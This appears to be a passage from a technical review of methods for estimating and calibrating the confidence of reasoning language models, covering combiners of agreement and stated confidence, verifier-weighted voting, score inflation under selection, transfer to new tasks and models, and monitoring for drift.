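| Boosted trees | σ(Σ fₘ(x)) | More, because the trees also learn thresholds |
| Small network over hidden states | σ(b + w·z), where the network computes z | Often thousands of traces |

Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each signal. It can't learn that entropy matters only when the attempts agree, unless a developer supplies a feature combining the two. Boosted trees can learn this without such a feature, because each fₘ is a small decision tree whose branches can depend on several signals at once. Each tree corrects errors left by the trees before it. A network over hidden states learns its own features, but it needs access to the language model's internals.

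A more flexible model doesn't guarantee a better result. Phillips and colleagues combined two signals using logistic regression and a small neural network, fitting each on 700 questions. On two of their three datasets, the two methods' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.013. On MedicalQA, a set of hard medical questions, logistic regression was better in all 12 comparisons, by up to 0.089. The language models answered only 17% to 23% of those questions correctly, which left fewer than 170 right answers to learn from. With many more signals, even logistic regression needs a penalty on large weights, as in Holistic Trajectory Calibration.

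### Averaging agreement and verbalized confidence

Del and colleagues tested the simplest combiner, an equal-weight average of agreement and verbalized confidence. They used three open-weight reasoning models on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in other sciences and related fields, and six that they grouped as humanities. They generated ten attempts per question, then repeatedly drew K of the ten to estimate how the scores would perform with K attempts. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, averaged over models and tasks.

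| Field | Confidence, 1 attempt | Confidence, 8 attempts | Agreement, 8 attempts | Average of both, 2 attempts | Average of both, 8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 81.4 | 79.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Other sciences | 73.8 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 72.6 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

In every field, two attempts with both signals ranked answers better than eight attempts with either signal alone. The same was true on 14 of the 17 tasks. The exceptions were AIME, GPQA Diamond and law.

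The large gain in mathematics depends heavily on AIME, which has only 60 questions but makes up a third of the average. Without AIME, the combined score from two attempts averages 81.6, compared with 81.2 for verbalized confidence from eight attempts. The gain over a single stated confidence drops from 12.9 points to 7.9, not far above the 6.4-point gain in the other two fields.

AUROC was nearly the same for almost any mixture of agreement and stated confidence, and fell only when one signal had all the weight. This is to be expected with two attempts, because agreement can only be 0.5 or 1. With equal weights, a pair that disagrees can outrank one that agrees only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher. Even with a weight of 0.25 on agreement, the gap must exceed about 17 points. The score therefore mostly sorts questions by whether the attempts agree, then uses confidence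 to order them within each group.

Further attempts added less. Del and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the two signals rose with the number of attempts and was lowest in mathematics, where combining them helped most. They also tried three ways of having the models reread a full trace and judge its reliability. None did much better than asking the model to state its confidence along with its answer, so a second attempt was a better use of computation.

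These results concern only ranking, because the researchers deliberately did not measure calibration. The average is not a probability. Suppose two attempts disagree, and each states a confidence of 0.9. At most one of them is right, and the method picks between them at random, so the chosen answer is right at most half the time on average, but its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

A developer who wants a failure risk should therefore recalibrate the average for each number of attempts, or fit a logistic regression to the two signals. Two attempts can rank the risk well, but eight are still better for choosing an answer, because an answer chosen from two may be no more accurate than a single attempt.

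### Entropy and a correctness probe

Semantic entropy can't separate right from wrong answers when the samples all agree. Phillips and colleagues tried to address this with a correctness probe, a logistic regression that takes the model's hidden state just before it starts to answer and predicts whether the answer will be right. They then used a second logistic regression to combine the probe's score with an entropy score, so the system could decide when to abstain.

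The study used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, with 700 for fitting, 150 for choosing the abstention threshold and 150 for testing. These are the AUROCs on the trivia questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

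For Llama and Ministral, adding the probe to semantic entropy made the ranking worse. Across all three datasets, the combination beat semantic entropy alone in only five of 12 cases. Each test set had just 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

The fitting procedure may also have contributed, because Phillips and colleagues fitted the combiner on the same questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on its training questions than on new ones, so the combiner gives it too much weight. This would do the most harm where the probe is the weaker signal, as it was for Llama and Ministral. The researchers acknowledge the problem and penalized large weights to limit it. A fuller remedy is to divide the fitting questions into five parts, train the probe on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every question has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on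 it, then fit the combiner on those scores.

The probe did help when the entropy signal was weak. Together, the probe and the average log-probability of the answer's tokens beat log-probability alone in 10 of 12 cases. But nearly all of the combination's performance came from the probe, since adding log-probability to it changed AUROC by at most 0.015 in either direction.

For Ministral on biomedical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but made abstention slightly more reliable. The average gap between the target and measured error rates fell from 0.071 to 0.061, probably because the probe distinguished between some answers that all had a semantic entropy of zero. For Qwen on the same questions, however, the gap rose from 0.197 to 0.389.

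### ChainUQ and features of the reasoning steps

A combiner can also use signals from each reasoning step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainUQ*, start with a small network that reads the hidden states of a finished response and gives a raw confidence in its conclusion. They then adjust this confidence using five groups of features:

- the raw confidence and the score for the conclusion
- the mean, lowest, highest and spread of the scores for the steps, and the gap between their mean and the conclusion's score
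- the average log-probability of the written tokens, and the average margin between the two likeliest tokens
- the number and length of the steps, and the distance between the average hidden states of the reasoning and the conclusion
- the share of steps that a larger language model judged to be supported and consistent

The method computes two scores, one by recalibrating the raw confidence alone and the other with a logistic model that also uses the features. It then averages them using weights learned separately for different score ranges. For example, if the feature-based score is 0.30 with a weight of 0.7, and the confidence-only score is 0.80 with a weight of 0.3, the result is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.45. Finally, the method corrects this result with isotonic regression.

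The table compares Brier scores for Llama-3.1-8B with isotonic regression on the raw confidence and with the full method.

| Dataset | Questions for fitting | Raw confidence only | With features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 3,702 | 0.157 | 0.049 |
| bAbI | 1,987 | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| MuSiQue | 1,208 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| StrategyQA | 160 | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The features helped a great deal on three datasets but hardly at all on StrategyQA, which had by far the fewest questions for fitting. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with three other models.

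Much of the gain may come from the model that judges the steps. It has 24 billion parameters, three times as many as the model that wrote the answers, and the simpler method has no such verifier. On every dataset except StrategyQA, the same model also judged whether the final answer matched the reference, so its judgments could influence both the features and the labels. However, it did not see the reference answer when it judged the steps, and two models with more than 70 billion parameters agreed with at least 94% of its verdicts on final answers, so shared labeling errors are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

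The ablations don't show which signals mattered, because Yu and colleagues removed parts of the small network, one at a time, but never removed the feature groups. Each removal made the Brier score slightly worse. The most useful missing test would use only the judged steps. If that did as well as using all five groups, a developer could replace most of the method with a verifier.

### Weighting votes by a verifier's score

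A weighted vote combines agreement and verifier scores by counting each attempt's vote in proportion to its score. Suppose three attempts at the fence problem reach 13, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and five reach 12, each with a score of 0.3. The answer 12 wins a plain vote by five to three, but 13 wins the weighted vote by 2.4 to 1.5.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, show why this is a sensible rule. If V(y) is the true probability that trace y is correct and P(y) is the probability that the model writes it, then

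P(y) × V(y)

is the probability that the model writes y and y is correct. Dividing by the total over all traces gives the distribution of traces among the correct ones. Sampling takes care of P and the weights take care of V, so an answer's share of the weighted vote estimates how often correct traces end in that answer.

An answer's share of the weighted vote assumes that at least one attempt is correct, so it isn't the probability that the answer is right. If five attempts give the answer 12 with scores of 0.02 and three give 13 with scores of 0.01, then 12 wins 77% of the weighted vote, even though the verifier gives each attempt at most a 2% chance of being correct. In tests by Kim and colleagues, replacing a verifier's own scores with shares of the weighted vote worsened the Brier score on AIME problems from 0.086 to 0.122, even with 64 attempts.

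Weighted voting usually chooses better answers than plain voting, but running the verifier takes extra computation. Fadeeva and colleagues measured both with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The average covers two mathematics benchmarks and one each in science, common sense and logic. Compute is in trillions of arithmetic operations per MATH problem.

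| Method | Average accuracy | MATH accuracy | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain vote, 5 attempts | 53.0% | 75.2% | 9.1 |
| Weighted vote, 5 attempts | 54.5% | 78.0% | 52.0 |
| Plain vote, 25 attempts | 56.2% | 76.5% | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, 25 attempts | 59.4% | 80.5% | 253.1 |

On average, 25 plain votes were more accurate than five weighted ones and used less computation. Five weighted votes were more accurate on MATH, which is close to the verifier's training data. On the logic puzzles, weighting five votes lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 51.4%. A verifier so much larger than the generator takes a lot of computation to run, so it is worth using only where it is accurate.

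Fadeeva and colleagues also used two verifier scores while the model was still writing. One score estimated whether the next step was correct, and the other whether the solution would eventually succeed. In the best setting, using both gave an average accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 61.8% for step correctness alone and 62.4% for eventual success alone. The gains are small, as expected from overlapping signals.

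Adding agreement can make a verifier less useful. Kim and colleagues compared voting with picking the attempt that scored highest on their probe, a small network that reads the hidden state at the end of each answer. These are the accuracies, in percent, when choosing from 64 attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Selection rule | MATH | OlympiadBench | AMC 12 | AIME | Omni-MATH |
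| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain vote | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 |
| Highest probe score | 74.3 | 51.1 | 52.7 | 49.0 | 33.4 |
| Vote weighted by probe | 75.0 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 32.1 |
| Highest process reward score | 73.9 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 33.9 |
| Vote weighted by process reward | 73.4 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 38.8 | 29.7 |

Weighting votes by the process reward model's scores did worse than picking the solution it scored highest on all five benchmarks. With the probe's scores, weighted voting helped on three benchmarks and hurt on the two hardest. A weighted vote adds the scores of matching answers as if each were independent evidence, but attempts often share an error. For example, thirty solutions with the same wrong answer and a score of 0.2 each would outvote five correct ones with a score of 0.9 each, by 6.0 to 4.5.

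### Ranking answers with boosted trees

Instead of fixing the rule in advance, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained boosted trees to choose among the sampled answers. They describe each distinct answer with five features:

- its length in characters
- its number of votes divided by the number for the most common answer
- its distance in meaning from the average of all the answers, weighted by votes
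- how far the most out-of-place step strays from the rest of its trace, averaged over the traces that gave the answer
- how many points in those traces resemble points at a similar depth in the other traces with the same answer

In one example, the model was asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the right answer, 42 times. The vote ratio for Koontz is 42/47, or 0.89, which gives the trees a measure of how close the vote was. Stephen King was also nearer to the average answer, so both the votes and the distance favored the wrong author. Only the other features could reverse the choice.

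Training compares pairs of answers to the same question and penalizes the trees for scoring a wrong answer above a right one, with the largest penalties for mistakes near the top of the ranking. With Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things, the method was more accurate with 18 samples than a plain vote with 99. Its advantage was much less clear on MATH-500. Marina and colleagues report that each feature was useful alone and that the combination did better, partly because the value of one feature depended on the others. The last feature is a total over traces, so it tends to rise with the number of votes, and a sum with hand-set weights would count popularity twice.

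The output is a relative score, not a probability. Training compares only answers to the same question, so adding 10 to all their scores would not affect training. A high score can therefore mean that an answer is the best of a bad set. To estimate the risk of failure, a developer would need to fit another model that predicts whether the top-ranked answer is right, using signals such as its share of the votes and its lead over the runner-up.

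### A network that reads all the attempts together

The Multi-Sequence Verifier from Kim and colleagues learns from agreement and content together, and it outputs a probability. It passes the hidden states of the answer tokens from every attempt through a single transformer layer. Different parts of the calculation compare tokens across all attempts, within one attempt, and across attempts whose answers match. The network also receives the share of attempts that gave each answer. Finally, it averages the log-odds of matching answers so that they get the same probability.

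The training set has 14,336 labeled traces, from 64 attempts at each of 224 problems. Doubling the number of problems did not improve the simpler probe. Training minimizes log loss.

To measure the benefit of processing attempts together, the researchers trained a version of the same network that processes each attempt separately. Its Brier score on AIME problems was 0.082, about the same as the probe's 0.086, while the full verifier scored 0.039 with 64 attempts. The improvement therefore comes from comparing attempts, not from a larger network. When choosing from 64 attempts, the full verifier was also more accurate than every selection rule in the table above, reaching 51.0% on AIME and 58.7% on AMC 12. With only four attempts, however, it was no more accurate than the best of the simpler methods.

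Kim and colleagues then removed the types of comparison one at a time, using a related version that reads 16 attempts and also scores provisional answers.

| Version | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full verifier | 0.038 | 0.953 |
| Without comparisons across all attempts | 0.040 | 0.953 |
| Without comparisons between matching answers | 0.045 | 0.922 |
| Without comparisons within an attempt | 0.048 | 0.945 |
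| Without comparisons within a single answer | 0.050 | 0.949 |

Comparing matching answers improved ranking the most, but reading the content of each answer and attempt improved the Brier score more than those comparisons did. The table may understate the value of agreement, because the version without the comparisons still received each answer's share of the attempts.

Learning from both sources also made the method resistant to bad answer matching. When the researchers replaced the algebra program that matches answers with a coin flip and retrained the verifier, its accuracy on Omni-MATH fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%, because it had learned to ignore the useless signal. The vote weighted by the probe follows a fixed rule and could not adapt, so its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, about the accuracy of a single attempt.

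The verifier took 0.006 seconds to score 16 attempts, so nearly all the time goes into generating them. Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, and for the main model they limited attempts to 4,096 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning models use on hard problems.

### Why confidence in a chosen answer is often too high

A score can be calibrated for attempts in general and still be too high for the attempt that a system chooses. Every score contains some error, so picking the highest one favors attempts that happen to be scored too high. The largest of these overestimates tends to grow with the number of attempts.

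Suppose a model gets every attempt right on half the questions and every attempt wrong on the other half. A verifier gives a score of 0.95 to 95% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones, and a score of 0.05 to the rest. Among attempts scored 0.95, 95% are right, so the verifier is perfectly calibrated. The system generates N attempts per question and returns the one with the highest score. On a question the model can't solve, the chance that at least one wrong attempt scores 0.95 is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, if the verifier's errors are independent.

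| Attempts | Chance of a 0.95 on an unsolvable question | Share right among chosen answers scored 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 19% | 84% |
| 16 | 56% | 64% |
| 64 | 96% | 51% |

With 64 attempts, an answer with a stated confidence of 95% is right only slightly more than half the time. The other attempts' scores can be used to correct this. With 16 attempts, about 15 score 0.95 on a solvable question, compared with about one on an unsolvable question. A combiner can easily tell these cases apart using all the scores, but not using the highest score alone.

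Evidence from Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. On MATH problems, the probe's Brier score for its chosen answers was 13% worse with 16 attempts than with four, and 27% worse with 64, though the answers became slightly more accurate. The Multi-Sequence Verifier's score for its own choices stayed within 4% of its starting value. The Brier score doesn't show whether the probe's confidence was too high or too low, and the results varied considerably between training runs. The process reward model's Brier score hardly changed as the number of attempts grew, so the effect also depends on the verifier.

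Choosing the highest score at every step can magnify the problem. Fadeeva and colleagues tested a beam search that kept the partial solutions with the highest product of step scores. Its average accuracy over their five benchmarks was 46.0%, compared with 47.9% for a single attempt, although it generated 34 times as many tokens. The search raised accuracy from 70.6% to 77.4% on MATH, where the problems were similar to the verifier's training data, but lowered it from 56.0% to 44.8% on science questions. Upward errors explain only part of this, because step scores can also favor correct steps that make no progress, such as restating the problem. A search guided by predictions of eventual success reached 58.7%.

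To check for inflation, a developer can run the selection process on labeled questions and keep only the chosen answer and its score for each question. If the average score exceeds the accuracy of those answers, the scores are too high overall, and a reliability diagram shows at which scores the problem occurs. The developer can then fit the recalibration to the chosen answers instead of to all attempts, and test it on new questions. This takes more labeled questions than fitting to all attempts, because 500 questions with 64 attempts each provide 32,000 labeled attempts but only 500 chosen answers. The developer should also repeat the check after changing the number of attempts or the selection rule, because the size of the inflation depends on both.

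## Whether the estimate holds for other tasks, models and kinds of question

Developers fit a combiner's weights and recalibration to one model's answers to one set of questions. When they apply it to other questions or another model, its probabilities can be wrong in three ways, each needing a different fix.

### Changed accuracy, changed signals and offsetting errors

**The share of right answers changes.** Suppose the model got 80% of the calibration questions right but gets only 40% of the new ones right, while the scores are distributed as before among right answers and among wrong ones. The prior odds of a right answer fall from 4 to 2/3, a factor of six. An answer scored 0.9 had odds of 9, which should now be 1.5, a probability of 0.6. The odds for every score fall by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, and the developer needs only the new accuracy to correct the scores.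 The 48-feature calibrator that kept its ranking but lost its calibration on Humanity's Last Exam probably failed mainly for this reason.

**The signal's meaning changes with the kind of question.** Disagreement among attempts suggests an error when a question has one right answer, but not when it has many, such as "Name an animal that lives in the desert." Correcting for accuracy can't fix this, so the developer needs labeled examples of the new kind of question. For example, one version of the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) predicts agreement from token probabilities. It was well calibrated on familiar data, but did worse than the raw probabilities when the researchers moved it from one mathematics dataset to another.

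**Subgroup errors can cancel.** As with the algebra and geometry answers earlier, a score can match overall accuracy but be too low for one group and too high for another. It may then stop matching overall accuracy when the mix of questions changes. Suppose an estimator gives every answer 0.70, and the model gets 85% of short questions and 55% of long ones right. The score matches overall accuracy if the two kinds are equally common. If long questions rise to 90% of the mix, accuracy falls to 58% and the score is 12 percentage points too high.

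*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tackles such errors by correcting scores within groups of similar answers. The best grouping depends on the data. On PopQA, grouping by topic gave a better Brier score than grouping by reasoning (0.114 against 0.129), but the two did equally well on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. For a new benchmark without labels, the method matches each question to the old topics, which may not suit the new benchmark.

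Transfer between similar tasks often works reasonably well. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), a correction learned on one set of factual questions reduced ECE on other sets by an average of 13.9 points, though it barely changed the ranking. It helped less when the transfer involved PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects.

A change in difficulty is more dangerous for a fixed threshold. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a threshold for when a language model may judge which of two responses is better. A threshold chosen for 10% errors on an easy benchmark allowed up to 20% on a harder one. A threshold chosen on the harder benchmark gave only 3.5% to 6.7% errors on the easy one, so the system abstained more than it needed to.

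*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) used the odds correction to separate a changed success rate from other errors. The predictor reads the first steps of a coding agent's run and estimates whether the run will succeed. Cao trained it on some agents and tested it on others, using 4,989 runs by ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. After correction for each agent's success rate, the errors for two new agents typically differed by only 2 to 4 points. But predicted success remained about 14 points too high for GPT-5 mini, and predicted failure about 11 points too high for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers should therefore test the predictor on each new agent, even if it transferred well to others. Neither error reappeared on a second benchmark, but there the predictor's estimates for GPT-5 mini were never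 high enough to predict success.

### One threshold or several

*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) studied a system that can verify only some of its outputs, for example by running unit tests on code. The aim is to verify outputs that are wrong, so Yang measured the hit rate, the share of verified outputs that turn out to be wrong.

The system scores each output by combining three measures of token uncertainty: the average negative log-probability, the smallest margin between the two most likely tokens, and an average that gives most weight to small margins. It divides the score by the expected effort of verifying the output, estimated from the length of the question. With a 10% budget, it verifies an output if this ratio is in the top tenth of those seen so far. The alternative divides outputs into four groups by expected effort and applies the top-tenth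 rule within each group.

Yang tested both rules on 500 programming problems from MBPP and 5,000 problems from MATH. The table gives hit rates at a 10% budget, and the change from using separate thresholds at budgets of 10% and 50%.

| Task and model | Share of all outputs wrong | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Change, 10% budget | Change, 50% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
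| Code, LLaMA3-8B | 64.4% | 71.2% | 88.2% | +17.0 | +5.3 |
| Code, GPT-4o-mini | 52.8% | 51.1% | 59.2% | +8.1 | +3.4 |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 63.6% | 67.1% | +3.4 | +4.3 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | 61.3% | 84.8% | 79.9% | −4.9 | +3.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 52.4% | 32.2% | −20.2 | +2.0 |

Separate thresholds helped on code but made results much worse on mathematics when the budget was small. A single threshold lets the system use most of a small budget where the ratios are highest, while separate thresholds force it to use some in every group. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, dividing the outputs into eight groups reduced the hit rate to 26%, barely better than choosing at random.

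A method that kept adjusting one shared rule as results came in did not reliably beat the fixed rule. Yang attributes this to the same score meaning different things in different cost groups. For GPT-4o-mini on code, the correlation between score and error was only 0.059 in the most expensive group, which is close to zero. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.256 in the third group and 0.157 in the most expensive.

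The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Each group has about 125 outputs, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09, and chance could easily produce the difference between 0.256 and 0.157. The counts below also show that the score was useful in the group that used the most compute. They are calculated from Yang's published rates for Qwen3-8B on code with a 20% budget.

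| Expected cost | Share wrong | One threshold: wrong / verified | Separate thresholds: wrong / verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 42% | 14 / 34 | 9 / 21 |
| Second | 50% | 17 / 29 | 16 / 28 |
| Third | 58% | 15 / 24 | 20 / 28 |
| Highest | 71% | 18 / 19 | 20 / 24 |
| All | 56% | 64 / 106 | 65 / 101 |

In the most expensive group, the single threshold picked 19 outputs, of which 18 were wrong, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Separate thresholds raised the hit rate from 60% to 64%, but found only one more error. Much of this gain may come from the groups' different error rates, because separate thresholds moved checks from cheap outputs, which were usually right, to expensive ones, which were usually wrong.

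Because separate thresholds can help or hurt, Yang proposes a warm-up test. The developer sets aside half of the data, with labels, and measures three things. The system uses separate thresholds only if

- their hit rate on the warm-up data is at least as high as with one threshold
- the variance of the four correlations between score and error is at least 0.002
- the highest and lowest error rates among the groups differ by at least 3 percentage points.

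With a 20% budget, the test selected separate thresholds for all three models on code and a single threshold for both models on mathematics. This kept most of the gains from separate thresholds and avoided the losses. For LLaMA3-8B on code, the hit rate was 80.4%, compared with 81.3% for always using separate thresholds.

The test's result probably depends mostly on the direct comparison of hit rates. With about 60 warm-up outputs per group on code, chance alone gives the correlations a variance above 0.01, so the second condition will nearly always hold. The test also needs many labels, 250 for code and 2,500 for mathematics. A developer who has that many could consider fitting a combiner that includes expected cost as a signal.

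### Longer reasoning and stated confidence

Changing how long a model reasons can also make an old calibration wrong. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that more reasoning can make models overconfident. They put 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B with four instructions about how much to reason, then asked for its confidence. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

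| Instruction | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% |

The model stated a confidence of 95% to 99% however much it reasoned. Its accuracy rose between the first and last rows, so its overconfidence halved, although the paper's title suggests the opposite. The paper reports ECEs between 0.015 and 0.104 for these answers, but those values must be wrong because they are smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap. Only 42% of the responses were usable, and the unusable ones may have been the less confident ones.

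Two other papers give better evidence for the effect. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how certain expert panels were about scientific statements. On climate statements, its overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 points as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. On statements from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, it grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points with 320 tokens. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every level of reasoning, more reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from the lowest level to the highest.

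Newer models can show the reverse. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports Brier scores for the GPT-5 family of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Brier scores can improve because accuracy does, so this doesn't show that the stated probabilities became better calibrated. Recent models are also not necessarily well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%.

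The direction of the change therefore depends on the model and on whether further reasoning corrects its errors. A developer who changes the reasoning setting should recalibrate rather than assume the old probabilities are now too high or too low.

### Questions with several right answers or none

In *Why Don't You Know?*, the kind of question also changed which of the 16 methods ranked answers best. The table gives each method's prediction rejection ratio, averaged over five models without reasoning training, and its place among the 16.

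| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | All kinds mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic density | 0.644 (1st) | 0.392 (11th) | 0.379 (10th) |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.611 (2nd) | 0.262 (16th) | 0.319 (15th) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 (6th) | 0.429 (1st) | 0.425 (2nd) |
| Average log-probability of sampled answers | 0.587 (7th) | 0.425 (2nd) | 0.426 (1st) |

Semantic density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the main one. If a question has N equally good answers and the model knows them all, each gets a probability of about 1/N, so a right answer looks as doubtful as a guess among N options. Vague questions make doubtful answers look more certain than they are, because the five models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time and otherwise picked one interpretation and answered as if the question were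 clear.

The researchers repeated part of the test on two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, with the five methods that need only text. For both models, verbalized confidence moved in the other direction, from fourth of five on questions with one right answer to first when all kinds of question were mixed. Its ratios on the mixed questions were 0.542 and 0.422, compared with 0.385 and 0.277 for the next best method. A developer who tested only on single-answer questions could therefore overrate verbalized confidence for some models and underrate it for others. All of these questions were short and factual, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning problems.

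### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer who knows a model's accuracy on new questions can correct the risk estimate for a change in accuracy, but measuring accuracy normally requires labels. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested whether token entropy could replace the labels. They summarized the token entropies of each response with ten statistics, such as the mean, maximum and several percentiles, and trained a random forest on these to predict whether the response was right. They then averaged its predictions over a new benchmark to estimate the model's accuracy on that benchmark.

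One study tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. After training on one easy benchmark (GSM8K) and one hard one (OlympiadBench), the average error on the other eight was 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini, 6 to 9 points for six other models, 12 points for Qwen3-8B and 15 points for GPT-OSS-20B.

The choice of training questions mattered much more than the choice of classifier. Across models, the median error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark and 6 to 16 points with four. Training sets with only hard questions did worst, because they gave the classifier too few examples of success. The sum of the token entropies alone had a median error of 10 points, compared with 8 for all ten statistics.

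The estimates remained inaccurate for some models even when Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on nine benchmarks and tested on the tenth. The median error was 18 points for Qwen3-8B and 20 for GPT-OSS-20B. For GPT-OSS-20B, the estimates still put the benchmarks in nearly the right order of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The method is therefore better for deciding which kinds of question to label first than for replacing the labels. An accurate average is also weak evidence that the estimates for individual answers are accurate, since errors within a benchmark can cancel. The study limited responses to 2,048 tokens, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on long traces.

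### Leading models and problems that are hard for them

Most of the studies in this report use open models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. Tests of leading closed models mostly cover verbalized confidence and sample agreement, so there is very little evidence on whether entropy or trajectory features would work for closed models.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on problems without known answers. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which predates the GPT-6 models, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were already settled or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs.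 The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, while a constant forecast of 10.3% would have scored 0.093.

The forecasts were still informative. The model settled 3 of the 61 conjectures that it rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 that it rated higher. The AUROC was 0.714, with a standard error of about 0.10 because there were only nine successes.

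The model may not be this overconfident in every use. It picked the problems itself, which favors problems it overestimated its chances of solving, and the study left out everything it rated below 50%. It also predicted whether a future attempt would succeed, not whether a finished answer was right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured models' confidence in their work on proof tasks and found an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's accuracy was only 41%, so a model can be fairly well calibrated on problems it often gets wrong. At the highest level of confidence, the calibration error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini.

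### Monitoring for drift and the labels it takes

An estimate that passes its tests can become wrong in use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that users' questions may change, and so may the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its rules for refusing requests.

Rerunning a fixed set of labeled questions can detect some of these changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends doing this whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. The rerun needs no new labels if software can grade the answers, but it can't detect a change in what users ask. To detect that, the developer has to label a sample of recent answers.

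Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that a daily test at the usual 5% level will almost certainly give false alarms within a year. Even 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of giving at least one. The paper proposes a monitor that limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the developer checks it.

Suppose the estimator gives every answer a probability of 0.9, and the developer wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 0.8. A simple monitor of this type starts at 1 and multiplies its value by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, after each right answer and by 0.2/0.1, or 2, after each wrong one. If accuracy is still 0.9, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, and the chance that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If accuracy has fallen to 0.8, the value reaches 20 after roughly 70 labeled answers. Detecting a fall to 0.85, with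 factors chosen for that case, takes roughly 250.

Real monitors can be slower, because the kind of error isn't known in advance. In a robot-tracking example from *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026), only 9 of 20 runs raised an alarm within 500 outcomes under heavy drift, and the median alarm came after about 143 outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of human labels with labels from another language model. This shortened the time to an alarm, and more accurate labeling models gave tighter bounds on the error rate.

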